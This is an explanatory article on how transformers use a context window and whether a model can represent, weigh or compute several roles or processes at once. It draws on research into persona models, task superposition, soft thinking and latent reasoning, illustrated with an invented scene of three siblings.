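# How many roles or processes can a transformer run in one context window?

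## What a context window stores and what one forward pass computes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. Users often ask a model to handle several things in one prompt, such as a scene with three speakers, a debate among five imaginary experts, or four variables tracked through a piece of code. How many of these a transformer can run at once depends on what "run" means, and explaining that requires some knowledge of what the network stores and what it computes for each word.

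The context window is the stretch of text, measured in tokens, that a model can draw on when it produces the next token. Its size is the limit that vendors advertise. A token is an entry in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list of text fragments. It can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. In Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*.

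An invented prompt asks the model to write a meeting between three siblings who must decide what happens to their late mother's house, and it gives each sibling a paragraph. Mara has secretly promised the house to a developer and wants to sell within the month. Tobias has lost his job, has told nobody, and wants to move in. Ines has found a later will and wants to wait until a lawyer has read it.

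### One token through the layers

Li and Wang (2025) define the decoder-only transformer, the type behind today's chatbots, step by step in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. The word "house" in the sentence "Tobias wants to keep the house" can serve as an example, assuming it forms one token.

A lookup table called the embedding turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google DeepMind, the list has 3,840 entries, according to the model-specification website ApX. At this point the vector for "house" is the same in every text. In Li and Wang's version, the model then adds another vector that encodes the token's position.

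The vector now passes through the layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens. Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query at "house" with the key of every token up to and including "house", turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Each layer does this in several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. One head might put most of its weight on "Tobias", and the vector at "house" would then also carry information about whose wish the sentence describes. Later tokens get no weight, a restriction known as causal attention.

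The feed-forward part is a small network that works on each position separately, so it can combine information that attention has collected there but can't move information between positions.

Both parts add their result to the vector and leave the old content in place. If h(i, ℓ) stands for the vector at position i as it enters layer ℓ, one layer does the following:

m(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + attention over h(1, ℓ), …, h(i, ℓ)

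h(i, ℓ+1) = m(i, ℓ) + feed-forward(m(i, ℓ))

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every token position has one. Each stream is a vector with thousands of entries, so it has room for many facts at once if each lies in its own direction. A single stream could therefore hold information about Mara, Tobias and Ines at the same time.

After the top layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. Sampling, a separate step outside the model, then draws one token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the next pass begins. Li and Wang's simplified model always takes the most probable token instead.

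### What remains after a pass

With causal attention, the vectors at earlier positions do not depend on later tokens, so the software does not need to run the whole text through the network again for every new token. Instead, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, at every layer, in the key-value cache. The network then processes only the new token, comparing its query with the stored keys at each layer.

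Entries in the cache don't change once they are written. If Ines tells Tobias about the will on page three of the scene, the entries for the paragraph that introduced him on page one stay the same. The news can only be stored at later positions, so attention has to pick those entries over the earlier ones whenever it matters what Tobias knows.

The equations also imply that later tokens can use a result only in layers above the one that computed it. Attention in layer ℓ uses only vectors that have passed through the layers below ℓ. Suppose an 80-layer model works out, in layer 60 at the word "house", that Tobias will vote against a sale. Later tokens can fetch that result in layer 61 or higher, but not in layers 1 to 60, because attention there uses less processed versions of "house". A chain of dependent steps that stays inside the network can therefore pass through at most 80 layers, even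 if it spreads over thousands of positions.

If the model writes "Tobias votes no", those tokens enter at the first layer in the next passes, and all 80 layers can build on them. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, works this way. Suppose a calculation has 200 steps and no shortcut, and each step takes up one layer and needs the result of the one before. A single pass through 80 layers cannot finish it. If the model writes an intermediate result after every 50 steps, four rounds are enough, provided that each result is short enough to write down.

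Li and Wang summarise earlier proofs that a transformer without chain of thought can solve only problems that shallow circuits (those with few stages of logic gates) can solve. With a chain of thought whose length grows as a polynomial of the input length, the same model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Some tasks need fewer layers than they seem to. Li and Wang cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can decide whether two points in a network are connected, without chain of thought, if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The number of steps in the obvious method therefore doesn't reliably show how many layers a task needs.

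Li and Wang treat the context window as working memory and prove that a transformer of fixed size with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with memory proportional to s. In their construction, each token encodes one memory symbol and the machine's current state. Each forward pass reads the symbol in the oldest token, applies the machine's rule, and writes a new token at the end of the window, while the oldest drops out. A program that takes t steps in s memory cells needs a chain of thought on the order of t × s tokens.

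The theorem implies that a transformer can run many programs by switching between them, as a computer with one processor does, if it can generate as many tokens as it needs. It can run as many as the context window has room to record, so the architecture doesn't impose a small limit. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training on ordinary text may not produce weights close to them. It also doesn't apply to computation within a single forward pass, before the model outputs a token.

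### Bytes and information

The cache is enormous compared with the text. Take a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and 2 bytes for every number. (A model often has more query heads than key-value heads, and several query heads then share one set of keys and values.) Each token leaves one key and one value per head and layer:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

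That is about 328 kilobytes per token, or about 43 gigabytes for 131,072 tokens. A sampled token carries far less, at most 17 bits (about two bytes) with a vocabulary of 128,000. It usually carries fewer, because most words are partly predictable from what precedes them.

Real models have figures of the same order. ApX lists Gemma 4 12B with 48 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 256 and 16-bit numbers. By the same formula, this makes 393 kilobytes per token, while a token from its vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits. However, 40 of the 48 layers use a sliding window of 1,024 tokens and need to store nothing older. Only the other 8 store the full text. If all layers have heads of the same size, this shrinks the cache for 131,072 tokens from about 52 gigabytes to about 9. By page ten, only those 8 layers can directly access a paragraph about Mara on page one. Any other information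 about her has to pass through the vectors of the tokens in between.

The 43-gigabyte cache holds no more information about the prompt than the tokens themselves, which take up only about 279 kilobytes (131,072 tokens at 17 bits each). The software computes the cache from those tokens and the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. The cache adds the results of computation already done, such as combined facts, resolved references, and perhaps a guess at how Mara will vote.

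The model also did that work without information about how it would be used. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a residual stream has no access to later tokens and no indication of how far off the end of the text is. Whatever the network computes in Mara's paragraph must therefore be useful for every possible continuation. If the last line of the prompt is a question about which sibling would gain most from a fall in house prices, the network will not have computed the answer in advance unless the question was easy to predict. It must then bring the relevant facts together at the end of the text.

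In the 80-layer example, an attention head delivers only one vector of 128 numbers, or 256 bytes, to a given position, whether it averages over ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Many heads in many layers do this, so the total is not tiny, but it is generally impossible to recover individual values from a weighted average of many. Schnabel and colleagues call the amount that a trained model can accurately move between streams its effective bandwidth, and they conjecture that it is small.

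### How long the windows are

In late 2026, leading models usually have a context window of a million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have a window of that size and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* also gives a window of a million tokens. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, citing the model card, reports that this limit covers input and output together.

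Context windows vary more among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, accepts a million tokens, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a maximum of 256,000 tokens for the Gemma 4 family.

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages, enough to describe many thousands of characters in a paragraph each. These numbers measure how much text a model accepts, but its accuracy can fall well before the window is full.

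### Roles, processes and four claims about them

A role is a character, speaker or point of view whose knowledge and manner the model has to reproduce, such as Mara, Tobias or Ines. A process is a procedure whose state changes step by step, such as a game, a counter or a calculation. If the siblings divide their mother's savings during the meeting and the model has to keep the remaining sum correct, tracking that sum is a process. The two overlap when a role has a changing state, as with a character who is counting on a share of the money. Other roles, such as a narrator with a gloomy tone, need hardly any changing state.

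The state of a role or process can be written or unwritten. Tobias's job loss is written state because it is in the prompt. His new suspicion of Mara, after her remark about developers, is unwritten as long as the text doesn't mention it. Until then, it exists only in the model's activations, if it exists at all. The model may instead derive the suspicion from the transcript only when Tobias next speaks.

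To say that a model "runs" three characters can mean four different things.

It can mean that the model represents several characters, with activations that hold information about all three siblings' secrets and goals, linked to the right names. Correct answers to questions about each sibling are some evidence of this, but they are not conclusive, because attention might retrieve a secret from the text only when a question requires it. Measuring the activations directly can provide stronger evidence.

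Running several roles at once can mean that the model weighs several characters as possible next speakers. Suppose a scene with three siblings reaches a pause where any of them might speak. A single forward pass might give "Mara" a probability of 50%, "Tobias" 30% and "Ines" 20%, and sampling then picks one. These probabilities don't show how much computation went into each option. They could come from a full estimate of what each sibling would say now, or from a rough estimate of who has been silent longest.

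The claim that a model computes several characters in parallel is stronger. If the last line of the prompt states a price for the house and asks for a one-word answer on whether a majority would vote to sell, the model has to work out three votes and combine them in one pass. Each vote depends on that sibling's own secret and goal. The model can do some of the preparation in parallel, Mara's in her paragraph and Tobias's in his, but everything that depends on the price has to wait for the last line. If the model may use a chain of thought, it can instead work out Mara's vote, write it down, and then do the same for Tobias and Ines, and it may well reach the same answer. A correct answer at the end of a long text is therefore no evidence of parallel computation. A test for parallel computation has to either leave the model no room to write or look inside the network while it works.

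Maintaining several characters means keeping the details consistent over a long story. Forty pages later, Tobias should still not know what Mara told Ines in the kitchen, the account balance should be correct, and Ines should still want her delay unless something in the scene has changed her mind. The cache never revises an entry, so each time a character acts, the model has to find the latest state among all the earlier ones or rebuild it from the transcript. A short summary after every scene makes this much easier because it puts the current state in the text, close to where the model needs it.

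These four claims are largely independent. A model could maintain three characters through an entire novel while working on only one at a time, as a human novelist might. It could also compute three votes in parallel in a single forward pass, yet lose track of who knows what ten pages later. Someone who reports that a model "can handle" 20 personas has usually shown one of the four, and the meaning of the result depends on which one.

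Researchers agree on most of how a transformer works but disagree about what trained models do with those mechanisms. One view is that the model represents many roles at once, and each token it writes is a choice among characters or tasks already present in its activations. Another is that the model follows one thread at a time, so a single process writes each part in turn for a cast of siblings or a panel of experts. A third is that the model works in parallel but is narrowly limited by how much information attention can bring from earlier tokens to the position where the answer forms.

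## The view that the model carries many roles at once

A language model learns by predicting text from a huge number of writers, so it has to allow for many possible speakers whenever it continues a passage. Several authors have concluded that all these speakers remain available in the model, and that a prompt only changes how probable each one is. If so, many roles could be active at once in a single context window.

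### Simulators, simulacra and personas

Much of this view's vocabulary comes from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Janus compares a trained model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though the people who obey them do. Similarly, the model, which janus calls a simulator, produces characters, or simulacra, whose goals are not the model's own. Characters with opposite aims can therefore "exist in parallel, e.g. in a story with multiple agentic characters", janus writes.

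The essay also describes these simulations as "lazily-rendered", which means that the model fills in details when the text needs them. A scene could then contain Tobias, the brother who has lost his job, while the network computes almost nothing about him until his next line. The essay doesn't settle whether the network processes Janus's parallel characters at the same time, even though they exist together in the story.

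Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, restate the idea in terms of probability. On their account, a chatbot maintains a "superposition" of all the characters that fit the conversation so far, meaning a probability distribution over them. They say each new stretch of text narrows this distribution, but the chatbot is never reduced to one character.

Their main example is the game of 20 questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. They argue that the chatbot, unlike a human player, doesn't choose an object at the start but only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so each answer narrows the set of possible objects. If the user gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier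 answers.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't store a secret object in its unwritten state. The key-value cache is the same at every regeneration, so the model should name an object stored there in the first turn nearly every time. It also shows that several objects had some probability in the forward pass where the model names one. But the model may not have had candidates in its activations during the earlier questions. It could have produced each yes or no from the text alone and arrived at objects only at the end. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the system explicitly represents the characters. They add that only a tiny subset of the characters has a probability well above zero at any time, and that a chatbot with a hidden scratchpad could avoid the effect by writing the object down.

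*The Persona Selection Model*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, gives a detailed version of the view. They compare a language model to an author who has to model the psychology of every character. In their example, a base model, which is trained only to predict text, writes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write this, the model has to represent Linda's beliefs and the intentions of both David and the story's implied author. This is a strong argument that a model can represent several roles within a few lines of text.

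Companies then train the base model further to turn it into an assistant. *The persona selection model* formally treats this training as evidence about a character called the Assistant. Each example raises the weight of personas that would have answered that way and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution over personas, so the prompt and random sampling both affect which version of the Assistant appears in a conversation. This claim is more modest than janus's, because the personas are alternatives and a conversation normally shows one of them.

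One of their experiments comes closer to showing two roles at work in the same forward pass. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a harmless sum about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, while the user is still speaking. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the tasks assigned to heads and tails, the assistant model clearly favoured the outcome Claude prefers, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

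So the Assistant's preferences affected someone else's line. The model may have been running the Assistant alongside the user. But training could also have pushed every speaker a little towards the Assistant, which would blend the two roles rather than run them side by side. Marks and colleagues don't think this and similar observations settle much about how the model works. In its summary of the post, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the persona selection model explains an important part of assistant behaviour, but less confident that the explanation is complete or will stay accurate as training after the prediction stage grows.

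In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) call base models "persona mixture models" and argue that assistant training makes a model's personality largely independent of the context. They compared seven open base models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations to test how well each kind imitates people. The base models gave real human replies about the same probability per token as their own output, while the assistant versions gave their own output a much higher probability than the human replies. This shows that assistant training narrows the range of wording, but it is only indirect evidence about the number of personas. If they are right, the view that a model carries many roles at once describes base models better than the chatbots most people use.

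### The mixture formula

The mathematics behind the view comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The right continuation is "Polish", because the examples pair names with nationalities. If they paired names with professions, it would be "a physicist". Xie and colleagues explain this ability by the structure of the training text. A document usually has one underlying concept throughout, as a biography does, and a model has to infer that concept to predict the next sentence. It infers the concept shared by a list of examples in the same way.

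When the prompt leaves the concept uncertain, the best prediction is an average over the candidates. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, write this for tasks:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ over tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of an output if the model were doing only that task. The second is the weight of the task, given the prompt. Instead of the sum, Xie and colleagues use an integral over concepts, and Kang and colleagues use an integral over the possible states of a speaker. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) applies the sum form to every token.

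Suppose Mara finds an unsigned note on the kitchen table that begins "I don't want to sell before". The model puts a weight of 60% on the writer being Ines, who is waiting for a lawyer to read the later will, and 40% on Tobias. The next word has a 70% chance of being "the", as in "the lawyer has read it", if Ines is writing, and a 20% chance if Tobias is. The model should then give "the" a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. If "the" comes next, Ines's weight rises to 0.42 / 0.50 = 84%.

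Xie and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the weight shifts to the right concept. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is multiplied by exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the examples fit the right concept better, r is negative and the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. The proof requires the concepts to be distinguishable, meaning that an example separates them by more than the error from stringing unrelated examples together. In this theory, several concepts keep substantial weight only while the prompt leaves it unclear which one is right.

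### Mixed examples in one prompt

Xiong and colleagues wrote prompts that deliberately left open which task the model should perform. Each prompt contained 20 examples of every task in a set, in random order, followed by one query. They tried 100 prompts per set on three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, and measured the probability each model gave to each task's correct answer.

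| Tasks in the set | How the probability was spread |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers and answer in digits, English, French or Spanish | Llama-3 favoured digits, Qwen-1.5 favoured English, GPT-3.5 had no strong favourite |
| For a country, give the capital, the continent or the name in capital letters | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| For two numbers, copy the first, copy the second or add them | Nearly everything went to the three correct answers |
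| For a word, give the first or last letter, in lower or upper case | All three models gave the last-letter tasks almost nothing, and wrong answers took a large share |

In every set, all three models gave a noticeable median probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks. For the query 91 + 83, Llama-3 gave the four tasks' correct answers about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, or 98% together. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition.

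They then tested whether a model must see mixed prompts in training to behave like this. They trained a small GPT-2 model, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, to return one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt used a single position throughout, such as the second or the sixth character. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples for these two positions, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%. When the researchers changed the proportions, the probabilities changed accordingly. A second model, trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly.

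This result fits the formula less well than it seems to. Suppose a prompt has 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, and each task would produce the other's answer 1% of the time. If one task governs the whole prompt, as in the training data, each example shifts the odds by a factor of 99. The first task has four more examples, so the odds in its favor are 99⁴, or about 96 million to 1. A model that follows the proportions in the prompt instead gives the tasks 60% and 40%. It behaves as though each example had its own task, drawn at the frequencies seen so far. Xiong and colleagues themselves call the formula an over-simplification.

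They also prove that the architecture permits task superposition. A transformer with seven layers and K attention heads per layer can perform K tasks at once. In their construction, the heads run every task on every example and compare the results with the given answers. A difference close to zero identifies the task. The network averages these identifications over all examples and uses the averages to weight the K answers to the query. The tasks run in parallel, and adding more requires more heads but no more layers. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training produces such a network.

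A trained model does not necessarily need a separate head for each task, so the number of heads is not a simple limit on the number of tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small attention models that learned several regression tasks. When a model had enough heads, it used a separate pair for each task. A model with only three heads for two tasks used all three for both, and one head contributed negatively to the first task and positively to the second.

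Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a two-digit number and examples of six tasks: repeat it, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it or square it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among each model's six most probable outputs. The count generally rose with model size, with one small exception, and the probabilities that larger models assigned to the answers also matched the mix of tasks in the examples more closely. However, the count depends only on rank, so it can include an answer with a very low probability.

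### What happens inside the network

A model that spreads probability over several answers could be running several computations, or one computation with a blended instruction. Xiong and colleagues studied task vectors, internal activations that encode the task defined by a prompt's examples. In Llama-3 8B, a prompt with examples of two tasks produced a vector roughly on the line between the two tasks' own vectors. When the researchers inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the model, the model gave probability to both tasks' answers. But compared with real examples, more probability went to irrelevant outputs and the split between the two answers followed the weights less closely, so averaging explains only part of the effect.

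Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how such a vector forms, mainly in the small model Gemma-2-2B. For each example in turn, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). The sum also recovered most of the full vector's effect on the model's answers.

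The weights in this sum depend on content. In some prompts, two out of three examples fitted more than one task, as when a letter operation leaves a word unchanged. The relevant attention heads then gave more weight to the examples that fitted only one task. This effect was stronger when the representation of each example could include information from earlier ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a related arrangement in another small transformer, where attention delivers a task vector and a later feed-forward layer infers the current task from it.

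If examples of different tasks add up in the same way, task superposition needs no special mechanism. The model would carry one blended vector through its middle layers, and the later layers would turn it into a spread of answers. The model would still be weighing the tasks, and its later layers would still have to compute more than one answer, but this would be far from running a set of independent processes. Finding out whether roles have separate subspaces inside the network requires direct measurement.

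### From several answers to several processes

The experiments show that a forward pass can give weight to several tasks and compute several short answers, but there can be fewer computations than tasks. The four addition tasks all use the same sum, expressed in four ways. An answer in words usually takes several tokens, and its probability is then the product of probabilities from several passes. The first token may not even require the exact sum. To begin the French answer to 91 + 83 with "cent", the model only has to determine that the sum is between 100 and 199. The six number tasks are a better test, because doubling a number and squaring it require different calculations.

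These tasks have no lasting state like the balance of the mother's savings. Each correct answer depends only on its query, and nothing has to be updated for the next one. The way a model spreads probability over one answer can't show that it keeps such a balance correct, let alone three balances at once.

### How sampling removes alternatives

The mixture formula also implies that the alternatives can disappear quickly once the model starts to write. Suppose roles A and B start with even odds, and A would say each of the words that appear with a probability of 0.9, while B would say them with a probability of 0.1. Each word multiplies the odds by 9:

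1:1 → 9:1 → 81:1 → 729:1

After three words, B's weight has fallen from 50% to about 0.14%, and practically all of the next prediction comes from A.

Xiong and colleagues report the same pattern and call it "generation collapse". After the first token, the model tends to predict tokens for a single task. For example, once it has written "cent", the rest of the number will almost certainly be in French. They regard this as the main obstacle to practical use of task superposition, and suggest that decoding methods that blend several tokens into one input might overcome it.

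The collapse may last only until the answer ends. Suppose the model answers a query in French and the prompt then adds another sum. The context now has 21 French examples out of 81, up from 20 out of 80. If the model weights each task by its share of the examples, as the small GPT-2 did, the weight of French rises only from 25% to about 26%, and all four tasks are available again.

Defenders of the view can also reply that many words do little or nothing to distinguish between roles. If A would say each word with a probability of 0.5 and B with 0.4, the odds in favor of A grow by a factor of only 1.25 per word, and it takes 30 words to pass 729 to 1. If both would say the same thing, the odds stay the same however long the text becomes. In 20 questions, learning that the object is smaller than a car leaves thousands of objects possible.

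Kang and colleagues make a similar point about people. A short list of traits fits many people, so two runs from the same description can produce characters who contradict each other. They don't consider this an error, because each run has picked out a different group of people who fit the description. An experimenter who wants to keep a new trait has to add it to the context, since neither the earlier text nor the activations computed from it contain the trait. The roles that remain possible are those consistent with the text so far, and the model has no record of which one it will end up playing.

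The formula treats roles as alternatives, so more weight for one means less for the others. Mara, Tobias and Ines are not alternatives in this sense, because the most probable account of the text is a scene that contains all three. Mara can speak for forty lines without making Tobias any less a part of the scene, and a line that starts with his name brings him back at once. Sampling therefore doesn't eliminate members of a cast the way it eliminates alternative roles. But the formula doesn't describe what the network computes for Tobias while Mara is speaking.

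## The view that the model follows one thread at a time

On this view, a scene with three siblings is one text, and the same model writes a line for Mara, then one for Tobias, then one for Ines. No separate process for Tobias keeps running during Mara's lines. When his turn comes, the model reconstructs him from the text so far and the results it cached while processing that text. Similarly, when the model writes a panel of five experts, it writes the fifth expert's answer after processing the other four.

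The other part of the case is that a forward pass can spread its probability over several continuations, but sampling keeps only one token, and the alternatives often become improbable soon afterwards. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary chain of thought as committing the model to one branch of the reasoning with every token, so a bad choice can lead to a wrong answer or a long detour.

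After sampling, the key-value cache still holds intermediate results from the position where the model scored the alternatives, but not the final probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proposed skipping the sampling step and feeding the whole distribution back into the model. Their method has become a test of the single-thread view because it gives the model several continuations at once and lets researchers measure what happens to them.

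### How soft thinking works

Soft thinking needs no training and changes only the chain of thought. Suppose the model is working out how Ines will vote and has written "Ines will vote to". The software drops the unlikely next tokens and rescales the rest, which leaves "wait" with 60% and "sell" with 40%. Ordinary sampling would now draw one of the two words and look up its embedding. Soft thinking looks up both and takes the weighted average:

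input = 0.6 × embedding("wait") + 0.4 × embedding("sell")

This vector enters the first layer at the next position as if it belonged to a single token. The next pass produces a new distribution, the software averages again, and so on. Once the most probable token is the marker that ends the reasoning, the model returns to ordinary sampling and writes its answer.

Zhang and colleagues justify the average as an approximation. To find the exact probability of an answer, one would have to follow every possible chain of thought and add up the results. For a single reasoning token t, that sum is

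P(answer | prompt) = Σ over t of P(t | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, t)

Soft thinking replaces the sum with one pass on the averaged token, and does the same at every later step. The two methods agree exactly only if the network's output changes linearly with its input vector. Suppose the averaged token is 60% "wait" and 40% "sell". "Until" follows "wait" 90% of the time and never follows "sell", while "now" follows "sell" 90% of the time and never follows "wait". A linear network would give "until" 54% and "now" 36%, so both continuations would remain likely. A network that follows one thread would give "until" about 90%.

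Even with the linear network, averaging would lose information about which words go together. The next input would average "until" with "now", and two averages in a row don't record that "until" belongs with "wait" and "now" with "sell". The model would have to keep track of the pairs in its activations.

Zhang and colleagues reported that soft thinking raised the average score of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, from 83.8% to 86.3% on four mathematics and science benchmarks and cut token use by about 12%. They took this as a sign that the model explores several paths in parallel.

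### What happens to the runner-up

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. The team, from Baidu, ran soft thinking on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, using Zhang and colleagues' software. They tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and one science benchmark. The table gives the average scores in percent. Greedy decoding means taking the most probable token at every step, and the last column shows a variant with added randomness.

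| Model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Soft thinking | Soft thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Some of these averages don't quite match the individual scores in the paper, which average 71.5 for soft thinking on the DeepSeek model, and 83.6 and 84.6 for the noisy variant on QwQ and Skywork. With either set of averages, plain soft thinking does worse than ordinary sampling on all three models.

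A third team, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), also found no gain in accuracy from soft thinking. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, QwQ-32B scored 77.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with ordinary decoding and at most 76.3% with soft thinking, although soft thinking shortened the reasoning by up to 12%. The competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, which is the entire difference between soft thinking and greedy decoding in Zhang and colleagues' own AIME result for this model.

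Wu and colleagues collected the distributions from almost a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B to find out why soft thinking didn't help. They compared three forward passes that differed only in the last input: the averaged vector, the most probable token alone, and the runner-up alone. The averaged vector nearly always gave almost the same prediction as the top token. Its prediction often differed from the runner-up's about as much as two distributions can.

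This is weak evidence by itself, because most soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the mixing weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96-to-4 split between two tokens. A vector that is 96% "wait" should behave like "wait" in any network. Where the weights were more even, they were often split between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than between two lines of reasoning.

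Wu and colleagues also ran a better test. They picked steps at which the two leading tokens would take the text in different directions, and mixed the two tokens with weights set by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. Then they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the vectors of earlier layers to show which tokens each layer would predict. In the first two or three layers, the predictions from the mixture increasingly overlapped with the predictions from each token alone. In later layers, the overlap with the top token rose until it was complete, while the overlap with the runner-up shrank. The network seems to start on both continuations and drop one in the later layers.

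Rizvi-Martel and colleagues went further and gave the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens equal weights. In QwQ-32B and the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the vectors in the middle layers were still close to those for the top token alone. The preceding text probably explains this, since the weights were equal and the same text had made that token the most probable. With three equally weighted tokens at every step, QwQ-32B still solved 94% of the problems in a standard mathematics set, compared with 97% with ordinary decoding, but it needed about 25% more tokens.

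The tendency to settle on one token comes from training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mixed random tokens in equal parts and fed them to Pythia-1B, a small open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. The entropy of the finished model's predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, but it stayed near the maximum in a copy with random weights. The drop appeared gradually across the snapshots.

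The logit lens interprets a vector only in terms of the next token, so it could miss a runner-up continuation that survives in a form that doesn't affect the next word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the full vectors for soft and ordinary tokens in QwQ-32B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.996, which leaves little difference between them that could encode a runner-up. But one candidate already dominates the ordinary soft tokens they measured. All these tests also require access to the embeddings, so outsiders can run them only on open models, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

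### Why noise helps

If the top token always wins, soft thinking should behave much like greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues checked this by joining the top token from each soft step. The resulting text resembled the greedy text far more than ordinary sampled text did. In what they call the "Greedy Pitfall", each step reinforces the path the model already favours. The benchmark scores only partly fit this, since soft thinking scored about the same as greedy decoding on the DeepSeek model, but lower on QwQ and higher on Skywork.

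Their remedy is to add a random number g to the logarithm of each token's probability p before turning the results back into weights:

weight(i) = exp((log p(i) + g(i)) / τ) / Σ over k of exp((log p(k) + g(k)) / τ)

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so with this noise each token ranks highest with exactly its original probability. The temperature τ sets how much of the other tokens remains in the mixture. When τ is near zero, almost none of them remains and the method becomes ordinary sampling. Wu and colleagues used τ = 0.5.

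This variant had the best average on all three models. The noise changes which token dominates, so different runs take different paths, as in ordinary sampling, but each run still follows only one. Wu and colleagues attribute the small remaining advantage to the extra information in the mixture. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the same kind of noise to train models on soft tokens by reinforcement learning, and warns that unfamiliar soft tokens can make a model's reasoning degrade or repeat itself.

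### Models trained to reason in vectors

None of these models had seen an averaged embedding in training, so their failure to use one may be weak evidence of what a transformer can learn. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had already trained models to use a similar kind of input. Their method, Coconut, takes the vector at the last position after the top layer and uses it as the next input, without first converting it to a token. They call this vector a continuous thought.

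Training starts with ordinary written reasoning. At stage k, continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Training only requires the thoughts to help with these predictions, not to encode the steps they replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on ProsQA, a set of puzzles made of invented categories. For example, given that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, the model might have to decide whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. The statements form a graph with many dead ends, and the solution takes three to six steps. A small GPT-2 model got 97.0% right with Coconut, 77.5% with written reasoning and 76.7% without any.

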